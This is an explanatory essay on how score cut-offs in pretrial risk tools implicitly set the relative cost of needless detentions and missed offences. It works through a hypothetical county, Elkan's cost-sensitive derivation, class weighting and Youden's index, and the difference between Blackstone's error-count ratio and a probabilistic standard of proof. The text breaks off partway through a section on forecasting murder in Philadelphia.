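# Cost Assumptions in Risk-Assessment Thresholds: Pretrial Detention and Related Decisions

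## Risk scores, cut-offs and errors in pretrial decisions

Pretrial detention is the jailing of people who face criminal charges but have not been convicted. Courts in the United States order it to make sure that defendants return for trial and to keep them from committing crimes in the meantime. Many American courts now use a statistical tool to inform the decision. The tool gives each defendant a risk score, an estimate of how likely that person is to do something specific, such as miss a court date or commit a violent crime, within a set period. Courts treat defendants who score at or above a threshold, or cut-off, differently from everyone else, for example by detaining them.

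With any cut-off, courts will detain some defendants who would not have committed a crime if released, and release others who then commit one. Lowering the cut-off means more needless detentions, and raising it means more crimes that detention could have prevented. So a cut-off usually implies some assumption about how the two harms compare, and often nobody has written that assumption down.

Zeng (2026), in *Jail Inmates in 2024*, counted 450,700 unconvicted people in American local jails at midyear 2024, 68% of everyone held there. That count includes some people held for reasons other than awaiting court action. Over the preceding year, those jails recorded 7.9 million admissions. The average stay was 31 days, a figure that includes people serving short sentences. Risk tools assess over one million defendants a year, according to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on the statistical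 limits of predicting rare violence.

### What a judge decides after an arrest

The U.S. Code's *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* (2024) gives federal judges four options. A judge can release the defendant on a promise to return or a bond that requires no money up front, release the defendant on conditions such as a curfew or regular reporting to an agency, hold the defendant for up to ten days so that another authority can step in, or order detention until trial. Release is the default. If a promise or unsecured bond is not enough, the judge must choose the least restrictive conditions that will "reasonably assure" the defendant's appearance and other people's safety. The judge may order detention until trial only after holding a hearing and finding that no conditions would be sufficient. For some charges, including serious drug offences, the law presumes this unless the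 defendant rebuts it.

The statute doesn't specify how high a defendant's risk must be to justify detention. It requires the judge to consider the charge, the weight of the evidence, the defendant's history and the danger that release would pose, and it requires "clear and convincing evidence" for the facts behind a finding of danger. That standard governs how sure the judge must be of the facts, not how probable a future crime must be. A judge could be certain that a defendant poses a 15% risk, but the statute doesn't specify whether 15% is enough.

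Pretrial decisions now consider both flight and new crime, but bail hearings once had only one purpose, to ensure the defendant's return to court, as Koepke and Robinson recount in *Danger Ahead* (2018). The Supreme Court still described them that way in 1951. Lawmakers turned towards dangerousness in the 1970s and 1980s, and new crime is now the main concern. Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022), call flight a distinctly secondary concern in practice. The two risks also have different remedies. Court-date reminders can raise appearance rates by roughly 30 to 50%, according to the *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, an initiative that helps courts use risk tools. Most studies of pretrial monitoring, however, have not found that it reduces arrests.

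### From a record to an order

According to Mayson's *Dangerous Defendants* (2018), a law article on how much risk justifies detention, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) was the most widely used tool in state systems in 2018. The PSA's point system is public, so anyone can trace how it scores a defendant.

The developers of such a tool use records of past defendants to find features associated with later missed court dates or arrests, and give each feature points according to the strength of the link. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* lists nine of these features, including the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, and the person's record of pending charges, convictions, incarceration and missed court dates. Four of them feed a score for failure to appear, seven a score for new arrest, and five a score for new violent arrest. For the new-arrest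 score, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives 3 points for a pending charge, 2 for a past sentence to incarceration and 1 for a past misdemeanour conviction. A defendant with all three has 6 points from these features alone, and a conversion table turns the total into a score from 1 to 6. For violent arrest, a total of 4 or more points out of 7 raises a "violence flag", so the tool applies a cut-off before any court applies its own.

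In New Jersey, which moved away from money bail in 2017, police choose between a summons, which lets the person go home with a court date, and a warrant, which needs a judicial officer's approval and sends the person to jail. According to the New Jersey Judiciary's report on 2022 to 2024, 37% of defendants had warrants in 2023. Court staff score the people in jail and work out a recommendation using the twelve steps in the New Jersey Judiciary's *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024). They check the charge first, and murder and certain firearm offences lead to "No Release Recommended" whatever the score. The score cut-off matters only for the other defendants, who get the same recommendation if they score 6 on either the failure-to-appear scale or the new-arrest scale, or if they have both a violence flag and a violent current charge. Most remaining defendants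 are placed in a grid of the two scores, with outcomes from release with little or no monitoring up to home detention or an electronic tag. Some charges then raise the recommendation by one level.

Whatever the recommendation, the law requires release unless a prosecutor files a motion for detention. If the prosecutor does, a judge holds a hearing and decides. The New Jersey Judiciary told legislators in 2026 that the PSA does not replace judicial discretion and that judges must also consider what the prosecutor and defence put forward. This accurately describes the procedure, but Mayson pointed out in 2018 that New Jersey's rules let a judge detain on the basis of the recommendation alone.

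Other places are supposed to use the same scores differently. The Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research guide tells courts to leave detention out of the grid, on the ground that detention is a legal question for a hearing, and to use the grid only once a judge has decided on release. A defendant with a 6 gets "No Release Recommended" in New Jersey, while a court that follows the guide would use that 6 only to pick release conditions. Koepke and Robinson argue that the frameworks that turn scores into actions contain crucial moral judgements which largely escape public debate.

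### What a score means

A risk probability means little unless the reader knows which event it refers to and over what period. Mayson collected the figures behind several "high risk" labels. Defendants in the top bracket of the federal tool had a 10% chance of rearrest for any crime before trial. Florida's high-risk defendants had a 16% chance of rearrest within six months, and defendants with the PSA's violence flag had about an 8% chance of rearrest on a violent charge in the same period. Stevenson and Mayson cite a still lower figure over a single month, a 2.5% chance of violent rearrest for the highest group of COMPAS, another widely used tool.

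New Jersey's figures are higher than Mayson's, probably in part because the state follows people for up to 22 months. Depending on the year, between 10.9% and 13.0% of released defendants with a new-arrest score of 1 faced a new charge, compared with 58.2% to 66.2% of those with a score of 6. For violent charges, the rates were 15.8% to 20.3% with the flag and 7.7% to 8.5% without it. All of these figures count arrests or charges, so they miss crimes that police never solve and include some people who did nothing. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* warns that the recorded data contain more false alarms where police watch one group more closely than another.

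The base rate is the share of the whole group that has the predicted outcome, and it varies widely by outcome. Among New Jersey defendants released in 2023, 17.6% faced a new charge for an indictable offence (roughly, a felony), but only about 1% faced one for the most serious violent offences or for the main firearm offences.

Risk scores are calibrated when, for example, about 20% of people scored at 20% do what was predicted. A PSA score of 3 is not a probability, so a court has to use its own data to find the local failure rate for people who score 3. The PSA guide acknowledges that a court new to the tool will not know this rate. The New Jersey Judiciary told legislators that the tool "accurately classifies defendants' risk levels", citing as evidence that failure rates rise with the score. This shows that the tool ranks people sensibly, which is useful, but a tool can rank people well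 and still overstate everyone's risk. Koepke and Robinson expect the tools to overstate risk because developers built them on data from before courts introduced reminders and other help.

Once a cut-off is in place, every defendant falls into one of four groups. True positives are flagged as dangerous and would have committed the predicted act, while false positives are flagged but would not have. False negatives are not flagged but go on to commit the act, and true negatives are not flagged and do not commit it.

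Nobody can check whether a particular detained defendant was a false positive, because a person in jail always turns up in court and has little chance to commit crimes outside. The court file records an appearance, but *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) explains that this appearance results from the detention and doesn't show what the person would have done if free. Jailing someone who would have gone quietly back to work therefore leaves no record of the error, whereas a robbery by a released defendant leaves a victim, and perhaps an arrest and a news story.

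The data behind the tools have the same gap, because they record outcomes only for defendants whom earlier judges released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses this as the problem of "selective labels". New Jersey's 58% to 66% covers only the released defendants who scored six, and those who stayed in jail may have been more or less dangerous. Researchers can estimate what detained people would have done by comparing them with similar people who were released, provided that the researchers know everything the judge knew. Utah comes unusually close to allowing this. Judges there made the first release decision from paper files, with no live hearing, and the researchers behind the field experiment in *Triage Score* (2026) obtained those files. Elsewhere, the methods for filling the gap rest on assumptions that nobody can verify. Even a good estimate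 gives only a rate for a group and cannot establish what any one person would have done.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical county, police arrest 1,000 people, and a tool estimates each person's probability of committing an offence before trial.

| Risk score | People | Expected offences |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 20 |
| 10% | 300 | 30 |
| 20% | 180 | 36 |
| 30% | 80 | 24 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 |
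| All | 1,000 | 130 |

We assume that the scores are calibrated, that nobody commits more than one offence, and that detention prevents any offence a person would have committed. If the county released everyone, it could expect 130 offences, a base rate of 13%. The results below are for detaining everyone at or above one of three cut-offs instead.

| Cut-off | People detained | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives |
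|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 20 | 110 | 850 |
| 30% | 120 | 44 | 76 | 86 | 794 |
| 20% | 300 | 80 | 220 | 50 | 650 |

In a real county, only the last two columns would be observable. The 220 false positives in the bottom row are calculated from the scores, and nobody could identify them among the people in jail.

Even the strictest rule is wrong about half the people it detains, and this has more to do with the base rate than with any sloppiness in the scores. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* gives the general condition. For a flag to be right in at least a share $\alpha$ of cases, when the base rate is $\pi$, it must satisfy

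$$\frac{\Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{would offend})}{\Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{would not})} \ge \frac{\alpha(1-\pi)}{(1-\alpha)\pi}$$

At a base rate of 13%, half of the people flagged will be future offenders only if the flag is 6.7 times as likely for a future offender as for anyone else. The 50% cut-off just meets this requirement, since it flags 20 of the 130 people who would offend (15.4%) and 20 of the 870 who would not (2.3%), a ratio of 6.7. At a base rate of 1%, about the New Jersey figure for the most serious charges, the flag would have to be 99 times as likely. Rescaling the scores does not help, because it leaves the ratio between the two flagging rates unchanged.

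That still leaves the county with three rows to choose from. Moving the cut-off from 50% to 30% detains 80 more people, 56 of whom would have committed no offence, and prevents 24 offences. Moving it from 30% to 20% detains another 180 people, 144 of whom would have committed no offence, and prevents 36 offences, or one for every five people detained. Stevenson and Mayson ask whether a 20% risk of assault justifies detention at that same ratio, and report "nothing approaching a consensus answer". The county must still set a cut-off, either openly or by default, as Mayson says of any place that adopts such a tool. Better records would make the table more accurate, but they would not settle which row to choose.

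## How a cut-off sets the relative cost of errors

A county that picks a row of the table commits itself to a range of views about how bad each error is. That range can be derived from the row with a few lines of algebra. The standard source is *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), a computer science paper about making decisions from predicted probabilities.

### Deriving the cut-off

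Suppose a defendant would commit an offence with probability $p$ if released, and each of the four possible outcomes has a cost, in any unit. Elkan notes that a cost could be wasted time or the severity of an illness rather than money.

| | Would offend | Would not offend |
|---|---|---|
| Detain | $C_{TP}$ | $C_{FP}$ |
| Release | $C_{FN}$ | $C_{TN}$ |

The expected cost of each decision is the average of its row, weighted by how likely each column is:

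$$\text{detain: } p\,C_{TP} + (1-p)\,C_{FP} \qquad\qquad \text{release: } p\,C_{FN} + (1-p)\,C_{TN}$$

Detention becomes the cheaper choice once $p$ is high enough. At the crossover point, $p^*$, the two costs are equal, and collecting terms gives

$$p^*\,(C_{FN}-C_{TP}) = (1-p^*)\,(C_{FP}-C_{TN})$$

The left side is the extra harm of releasing someone who would offend, times the chance that this defendant is such a person. The right side is the extra harm of detaining someone who would not, times the chance of that. Solving for $p^*$:

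$$p^* = \frac{C_{FP}-C_{TN}}{(C_{FP}-C_{TN})+(C_{FN}-C_{TP})}$$

The cut-off depends on the four costs only through the ratio of two differences, so multiplying both differences by the same number does not change it. Elkan adds the condition that both differences must be positive, meaning that a wrong decision always costs more than the right one would have. If detaining a harmless person were no worse than releasing them, detaining everybody would minimize the total cost.

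The simplest version of the table sets the cost of both correct decisions at zero. Then $R = C_{FN}/C_{FP}$ is the cost ratio, the number of times worse a false negative is than a false positive, and

$$p^* = \frac{1}{1+R} \qquad\qquad R = \frac{1-p^*}{p^*}$$

| Cut-off | Cost ratio (false negative : false positive) |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1:3 |
| 0.50 | 1:1 |
| 0.33 | 2:1 |
| 0.25 | 3:1 |
| 0.20 | 4:1 |
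| 0.09 | 10:1 |
| 0.01 | 99:1 |

If four people each have a 25% risk of offending, on average one would offend and three would not. Detaining all four therefore means three needless detentions for one prevented offence. A county that is indifferent to that trade treats a missed offence as three times as bad as a needless detention, a 3:1 ratio. Doctors reason the same way. With a treatment threshold of 10%, they accept up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, according to *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022).

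The base rate does not appear in the formula. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a hypothetical cancer that 26% of female patients and 22% of male patients have. If missing a cancer is four times as bad as giving needless chemotherapy, the doctor should treat anyone whose risk of cancer is above 20%. The lower rate among men means that fewer of them exceed this cut-off, but the cut-off is the same for both sexes. Some common ways of choosing a cut-off break this rule, as shown below.

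### When a correct detention is also a harm

Setting the cost of a correct detention at zero is convenient but hard to defend. A defendant who would have committed a burglary loses the same weeks of freedom, and perhaps the same job, as one who would not, and the jail costs the county the same. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, count this harm whenever the judge detains. Call the harm of a detention $D$ and the harm of the crime $V$:

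| | Would offend | Would not offend |
|---|---|---|
| Detain | $D$ | $D$ |
| Release | $V$ | $0$ |

Detaining now costs $D$ for certain and releasing costs $pV$ on average, so the two are equal at

$$p^* = \frac{D}{V}$$

In Corbett-Davies and Goel's example, preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of a detention, so the court should detain anyone with at least a 50% chance of committing a crime.

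Under this table, a cut-off of 0.25 means that the crime is four times as bad as the detention. This is the same judgement as the 3:1 cost ratio that the cut-off implied under the simpler table. Releasing someone who goes on to offend causes harm $V = 4D$ but spares that person a detention, so the total harm is $3D$ greater than under the right decision. Needlessly detaining someone adds harm of $D$, so the ratio between the two errors is 3:1. In general, a cost ratio of $R$:1 means that the crime is $R+1$ times as bad as the detention.

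Mixing up the two scales can lead a county to detain people it would otherwise release. Suppose county officials decide that the typical offence is four times as bad as the typical detention. The right cut-off is then 25%. If an analyst mistakes the 4 for the cost ratio $R$ in $1/(1+R)$, the cut-off becomes 20%, and the 1,000-person county also detains the 180 people who score exactly 20%. The confusion matters less at low cut-offs, since a 10% cut-off means a ratio of 9:1 between the errors and 10:1 between the crime and the detention.

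Elkan found a related error in a well-known set of German loan records. The costs supplied with the data were 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. But refusing a loan leaves the bank's money unchanged whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both kinds of refusal should have the same cost. Elkan gives an example with four applicants, in which one borrows and repays, one borrows and defaults, and two are refused, only one of whom would have repaid. The bank gains 1 and loses 5, for a net loss of 4. If all four instead borrowed and repaid, the bank would gain 4. The difference is 8, but the supplied costs make it 6.

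The error leaves the cut-off alone, though. Either way the bank should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above one in six. An errors-only table gets the cut-off right and the total harm wrong. The 1,000-person county shows the same thing, taking a detention as 1 unit of harm and a crime as 4:

| Rule | Errors only, at 3:1 | Counting every detention |
|---|---|---|
| Release everyone | 390 | 520 |
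| Detain at 50% and above | 350 | 480 |
| Detain at 30% and above | 334 | 464 |
| Detain at 20% and above | 370 | 500 |
| Detain everyone | 870 | 1,000 |

The 30% cut-off comes out best in both columns, which differ by 130 in every row, one unit for each person who would have offended. A county can use either column to choose a cut-off, but it needs the right-hand one to know how much harm its system does or to compare itself with a place that has a different base rate.

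Both tables assume that detention prevents the offence, an assumption that is less safe for milder interventions such as cash bail. *Triage Score* sorts defendants by what they would do with bail and without it. Some would stay out of trouble either way, some would be rearrested either way, and bail would stop some from offending but lead others to offend. If an intervention prevents only a share $e$ of the offences, the cut-off becomes $D/(eV)$. For a crime four times as bad as the intervention, the cut-off rises from 25% to 50% if the intervention works only half the time. A court that applies a detention cut-off to a weaker measure therefore changes the trade-off.

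### Categories imply a range

Real tools sort people into groups, so risk rises in steps from group to group. In the invented county, nobody has a risk between 20% and 30%. If the county detains the 30% group and releases the 20% group, its decisions are consistent with any cut-off in that gap, and each cut-off implies a different cost ratio. Detaining people at 30% makes sense only if the ratio is at least $0.7/0.3 = 2.33$, and releasing people at 20% only if it is at most $0.8/0.2 = 4$.

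| Rule | People detained | Cost ratios that fit | Crime compared with detention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everyone | 0 | up to 1 | up to 2 times as bad |
| Detain at 50% and above | 40 | 1 to 2.33 | 2 to 3.33 times |
| Detain at 30% and above | 120 | 2.33 to 4 | 3.33 to 5 times |
| Detain at 20% and above | 300 | 4 to 9 | 5 to 10 times |
| Detain at 10% and above | 600 | 9 to 19 | 10 to 20 times |
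| Detain everyone | 1,000 | 19 or more | 20 times or more |

The boundaries match the trade-offs between rows. For example, lowering the cut-off from 30% to 20% adds 144 needless detentions and prevents 36 more offences, a ratio of 4 to 1. These marginal ratios are unrelated to the ratio of the tool's total errors (76 false positives to 86 false negatives at the 30% cut-off).

The same range appears wherever scores are discrete. *One Curve, Different Weights* (Baranovski, 2026) gives the example of three scores with true risks of 10%, 30% and 90%, where every threshold between 10% and 30% produces identical decisions. Inferring a single cost ratio from such a system can mislead. In the cancer example, Bakalar and colleagues imagine a clinic that treats women from the 25% risk group upwards and men from the 16% group upwards. They infer ratios of 3 for women and 5 for men, and conclude that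 the clinic treats a missed cancer as worse in a man. But each figure comes from the lowest-risk group treated, so it is only the bottom of a range. The women's treatment is consistent with any ratio from 3 to 5, and the men's with any from 5 to 9. The ranges meet at exactly 5, where treating and not treating the 16% group (one in six, before rounding) have equal expected costs. The conclusion therefore holds unless both ratios are exactly 5, but the gap between them may be smaller than "3 against 5" suggests.

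The formula also needs a probability, but many tools give only a score. Bakalar and colleagues distinguish the decision threshold, the score at which the action changes, from the implied threshold, the rate at which people with that score actually do the predicted thing. The two are equal only when the scores are calibrated probabilities. New Jersey's recommendation against release at a new-arrest score of 6, where the rate of new charges was 58% to 66%, fits any cost ratio above roughly 0.5 to 0.7. It is therefore compatible even with the view that a needless detention is worse than a missed new charge, which is often for a minor offence.

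Mayson puts the chance of violent rearrest for people with the PSA's violence flag at about 8%. A court that detained all of them to prevent violence would be treating a violent rearrest as at least 11.5 times as bad as an unnecessary detention. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* expresses the same arithmetic as a "Number Needed to Detain", which is one divided by the share of flags that are correct. Here, the court would detain between 12 and 13 people for each violent rearrest prevented. The 8% is an average over everyone flagged, and people who only just earn the flag probably have a lower risk, so the ratio for them is probably higher than 11.5:1.

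### Ratios that nobody chose

Usually an analyst trains a model and accepts some settings, which produce a cut-off. Agencies seldom start with a cost ratio and derive the cut-off from it. Russell (2020) observes in *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* that most justice systems take no explicit position on which error is worse or by how much. Russell points to validation studies of youth risk tools in Hennepin County and New York State that do not examine false positives or false negatives. In the 1,000-person county with its 13% base rate, some common settings still have the following consequences.

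| Way of setting the cut-off | Effective cut-off | Implied cost ratio | People detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software default of 0.5, or highest accuracy | 50% | 1:1 | 40 or none |
| "Balanced" class weights, then 0.5 | 13% | 6.7:1 | 300 |
| Highest sensitivity plus specificity | 13% | 6.7:1 | 300 |
| The 120 highest scores | 30% | 2.33:1 to 4:1 | 120 |

Scikit-learn, a free and widely used machine-learning library, by default predicts "yes" whenever the estimated probability is above 0.5. Its guide, *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, calls such hard-coded rules "most certainly not ideal for most use cases". *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (Berk, Bleich and colleagues, 2018) describes 0.50 as a widespread default that implicitly treats the two errors as equally costly. In the fuller table, a 0.5 cut-off means that the crime is exactly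 twice as bad as the detention.

Choosing the cut-off with the highest accuracy also treats the two kinds of error as equally costly, because accuracy counts every error once. In the county, releasing everyone produces 130 errors, and so does detaining only the 40 people at 50% risk, so the table lists "40 or none". When the outcome is rare, a cut-off of 0.5 usually flags almost nobody. People who dislike that result tend to blame the model, but it comes from the 1:1 cost ratio.

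A cut-off chosen by weighing costs can be very far from this default. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) audits a standard dataset on telephone contract cancellations, for which almost all published studies report results at 0.5. It values a lost customer at 24 months of charges and a retention offer at $50, which it counts whether or not the customer was going to leave. This is the fuller cost table, with the offer in place of detention. The cut-off with the lowest total cost was between 0.04 and 0.07, which implies that losing a customer costs 14 to 25 times as much as an offer.

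Software that asks for a cost ratio may define it in the reverse of the order used here. The What-If Tool's *Relationship Between Cost Ratio and Thresholds*, part of the guide to a Google program for inspecting models, defines the ratio as the cost of a false positive divided by that of a false negative, with a default of 1.0. Entering 2 there gives a cut-off of 0.67, while a 2:1 ratio in the order used here gives 0.33.

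An analyst can also build the cost ratio into a model's training through class weights, which make some past cases count for more than others. Elkan proved that multiplying the number of negative cases by $t/(1-t)$ makes a method that cuts at 0.5 behave as if it cut at $t$. For a 0.25 cut-off, that means counting each person who did not offend as a third of a case or, equivalently, each person who did offend three times. This 3:1 weighting is the cost ratio. If the analyst sets no weights, every case counts once and the ratio is 1:1. Russell argues that leaving this default in place is as much a value judgement as changing it.

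The direction of a cost ratio is easy to get wrong. Berk and colleagues wanted to treat wrongly predicting a missed court date as twice as bad as failing to predict one, a ratio of 1:2. One passage of their paper gives the double weight to people who missed court, which doesn't match that aim, and a later passage gives it to people who appeared, which does.

Scikit-learn's *compute_class_weight* also has a "balanced" option, which gives each class a weight equal to the total number of cases divided by the product of the number of classes and the size of that class. In the county, each of the 130 people who would offend gets a weight of $1000/(2 \times 130) = 3.85$, and each of the other 870 gets $0.575$, a ratio of 6.7:1. In general the ratio is $(1-\pi)/\pi$, where $\pi$ is the base rate. The option equalises the total weight of the two classes, so it can weight the two kinds of error very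 unequally. At a base rate of 1%, one missed offence counts as much as 99 needless detentions.

Balancing the training data also distorts the scores. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested this on records of 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour on or near an ovary, 20% of whom had a malignant one. An ordinary model with a 50% cut-off detected 31% of the malignant tumours and correctly cleared 96% of the benign ones. When they resampled the training data to contain equal numbers of malignant and benign tumours, the model detected roughly 70 to 75% of the malignant tumours and cleared about the same share of the benign ones. Lowering the ordinary model's cut-off to 19% had a similar effect, but the balanced models strongly overestimated the probability of cancer.

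In the county, if balancing shifted the scores as the algebra predicts, a defendant with a true risk of 20% would appear on the judge's screen as 63%, and one with a true risk of 13% as 50%. A judge who read those numbers as probabilities would greatly overestimate the risk, even if the flags were exactly the ones the county wanted. Elkan advised training on the data as they are and then applying the cost ratio openly, at the cut-off, because rebalancing has little effect on the classifiers that some standard methods produce. An analyst who rebalances may therefore not get the ratio that the weights were meant to impose.

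A jail with 120 free places, or a monitoring programme with 120 ankle tags, can take the 120 people with the highest scores. The cut-off is then the lowest score among them. With 300 places, the cut-off would imply a cost ratio of 4 to 9, and with 40 places a ratio of 1 to 2.33, though nobody's opinion of crime or detention had changed. A defendant with a score of 20% would stay in jail in a quiet month and go home in a busy one.

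*Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) proposes that an agency first work out the cut-off its priorities call for and raise it only if there are too few places, so that capacity sets the cut-off when places run short. An observer can then infer less about the agency's priorities. If a shortage forced the county to raise its cut-off to 30%, detaining the 30% group still suggests a ratio of at least 2.33, but releasing the 20% group no longer implies an upper limit. If the county fills its places merely because it has them, an observer can't infer the lower limit either.

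Sensitivity is the share of future offenders whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else whom it does not flag. Many researchers choose the cut-off with the highest sum of the two, which also maximizes Youden's index. The statistician W. J. Youden wrote in 1950 that the index treats false positives and false negatives as equally undesirable. Smits (2010) showed in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* that this is true only when the base rate is 50%.

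This is because sensitivity and specificity are shares of groups of different sizes. In the county, catching one more future offender raises sensitivity by 1/130, and needlessly flagging one more person lowers specificity by 1/870. Their sum therefore gives one miss the same weight as 870/130, or 6.7, false alarms. Balanced weights give the same ratio, which leads to the 20% cut-off, where sensitivity is 62% and specificity is 75%. With Smits's figures, the ratio is 3:1 at a base rate of 25% and 1:3 at a base rate of 75%.

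Smits found it hard to imagine an oncologist judging a missed lung cancer differently in men and women merely because the disease is more common in men. He accepted that the method can suit mass screening, where the disease is rare and a positive result only sends someone to a doctor. That justification does not apply to pretrial detention, because a night in jail is just as harsh in a county with little crime. If the base rate in the invented county fell from 13% to 5%, the method's ratio would rise from 6.7:1 to 19:1, and a missed offence would count for nearly three times as much because offences had become rarer.

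Analysts can arrive at this ratio while trying to avoid the default cut-off of 0.5. Scikit-learn offers a tool that searches for a better cut-off, and unless the user picks another goal, it maximises balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The search therefore replaces a 1:1 ratio with one set by the base rate.

A generalised version of Youden's index takes a cost ratio as an input, and *Comparing two approaches for modelling the loss given default of credit cards* (2026) confirms that it reduces to the ordinary index when that ratio is $(1-\pi)/\pi$. But an explicit ratio does not always express a judgement about the relative cost of errors. The paper explains that lenders would rather overestimate losses than underestimate them, which calls for a ratio above 1. Yet it chooses the ratio mainly by how closely the resulting predictions match actual losses, and settles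 on 0.83, which treats a missed loss as less costly than a false alarm.

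## Counting errors is not the same as weighing them

The error-count ratio is the number of false positives a tool produces divided by the number of false negatives. It is easy to calculate from a table of results, and people often mistake it for a cost ratio. In the invented county, detaining everyone at 30% and above produces 76 false positives and 86 false negatives, a ratio of 0.9. This rule only makes sense for officials who think a missed offence is 2.33 to 4 times as bad as a needless detention, but someone who read 0.9 as a cost ratio would conclude that they think the two errors are about equally bad.

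| Cut-off | False positives | False negatives | Error-count ratio | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 110 | 0.2 | 1 to 2.33 |
| 30% | 76 | 86 | 0.9 | 2.33 to 4 |
| 20% | 220 | 50 | 4.4 | 4 to 9 |
| 10% | 490 | 20 | 24.5 | 9 to 19 |

The last two columns agree only at the 20% cut-off, and that is a coincidence. The cost ratio depends only on the groups just above and below the cut-off, while the error count covers everyone the tool scored, including people no one considered detaining. Of the 86 false negatives, 50 come from the groups with a 5% or 10% risk.

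Suppose a neighbouring county uses the same tool and the same 30% cut-off, but its police also arrest another 400 people with a 5% risk. The county releases them all, 20 of them offend, and the error-count ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.7. If the police instead arrested an extra 200 people with a 50% risk, the county would detain them all, 100 of them needlessly, and the ratio would rise to 2. In both cases, the two counties would treat any given defendant the same way.

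The best cut-off minimises the total harm from both kinds of error. When the error-count ratio equals the cost ratio, the two kinds do equal harm, but the total is not necessarily at its lowest. At a 3:1 cost ratio, the county's best cut-off is 30%, where missed offences account for 258 units of harm and needless detentions for 76.

### Blackstone's ten guilty persons

A famous error ratio in law comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in the 1760s that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". Convicting an innocent person is a false positive, so Blackstone was comparing ten false negatives with one false positive. Cullerne Bown (2018), in *The Criminal Justice System as a Problem in Binary Classification*, points out that the line is part of an argument for treating certain evidence with caution, which includes a rule against convicting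 anyone of murder unless the body can be produced.

Later scholars converted the saying into a standard of proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* traces this use of decision theory to articles by Kaplan in 1968 and Cullison in 1969. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the cost ratio is 1:10 in the order used here, and the cut-off is $1/(1+0.1)$, or 91%. Many writers concluded that jurors should convict only when at least 91% sure of guilt, and that jurors who did so would free ten guilty people for every innocent person they convicted.

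The first conclusion follows if the ten is a cost, but the second does not, as DeKay (1996) showed in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*. A 91% standard can produce any ratio of errors, depending on how well juries tell guilty defendants from innocent ones and on what share of defendants are guilty.

Two hypothetical courts, whose jurors all apply the 91% rule perfectly, illustrate this. The first hears 1,000 cases, in which 800 defendants are 95% likely to be guilty and 200 are 5% likely. Its juries convict the 800, of whom 40 are innocent, and acquit the 200, of whom 10 are guilty. They convict four innocent people for every guilty person they free. The second court also hears 1,000 cases, but 500 defendants are 99% likely to be guilty and the other 500 are 60% likely. Its juries convict 5 innocent people and free 300 guilty ones,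 so they free 60 guilty people for every innocent person they convict. Hamer (2004), in *Probabilistic standards of proof, their complements and the errors*, notes that nobody can work out the errors a standard will produce without assuming how certain the cases are.

DeKay advised keeping probability thresholds but not aiming for a particular ratio of errors. Lowering the standard of proof still predictably reduces the number of wrongful acquittals per wrongful conviction. DeKay argued that Justice Harlan had claimed only this in *In re Winship*, the 1970 Supreme Court case on proof beyond reasonable doubt, and that critics had misread Harlan as promising many more wrongful acquittals than wrongful convictions. DeKay also found that the Court had discussed both ratios of error counts and ratios of error weights without equating them. It came close in *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978), when it called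 a 10:1 weighting of errors "perhaps not an unreasonable assumption". The researchers who proposed that weighting had taken it from Blackstone's count, which the Court did not mention.

Cullerne Bown rejects Kaplan's entire approach but considers DeKay's conclusion correct and unrefuted. American courts still favor counting errors. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) observe that judges avoid defining reasonable doubt but readily endorse exact numbers for the errors. According to Cullerne Bown's online survey, *Blackstone's Ratio in contemporary jurisprudence*, the preferred number of guilty people acquitted per innocent person convicted has ranged from 1 in Florida to 100 in Oklahoma. A judge can tell jurors how sure to be but can't control how strong the evidence is in the cases that reach trial, which also affects the ratio. The law professor Daniel Epps pointed out in 2015 that there is no way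 to measure how many verdicts of each kind are wrong, so nobody can check the result.

Some scholars think Blackstone's ratio is the wrong basis for a standard of proof. Keith Findley would drop the numbers, arguing that the burden of proof rests on the idea that a government does something worse than a private criminal when it deliberately takes an innocent person's liberty. Laudan (2008), in *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice*, also thinks the ratio is the wrong basis, but would instead compare an innocent person's risk of being falsely convicted with the risk of becoming the victim of someone whom a court wrongly acquitted.

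Blackstone's ratio is also used outside trials. In *Estimating Empirical Blackstone Ratios in Two Settings*, Bushway applies it to murder cases and to hiring, and concludes from it that policymakers can specify the trade-off between errors. They can do so by specifying the cost of each error, but specifying a count of errors may give them a cut-off that contradicts their own priorities, as happened in Philadelphia.

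### Forecasting murder in Philadelphia

In *Forecasting Murder*, Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009) built a model for Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department to forecast which people on probation or parole would be charged with homicide or attempted homicide within two years, so that the department could supervise them more closely. The researchers asked officials how bad each kind of error would be. The officials considered missing a future murderer very serious. False alarms did not especially trouble them, since the main loss would be the expense of extra services, which might help the person anyway. When pushed for a number, they broadly agreed that a miss was about ten times as bad as a false alarm, a stated cost ratio of 10:1.

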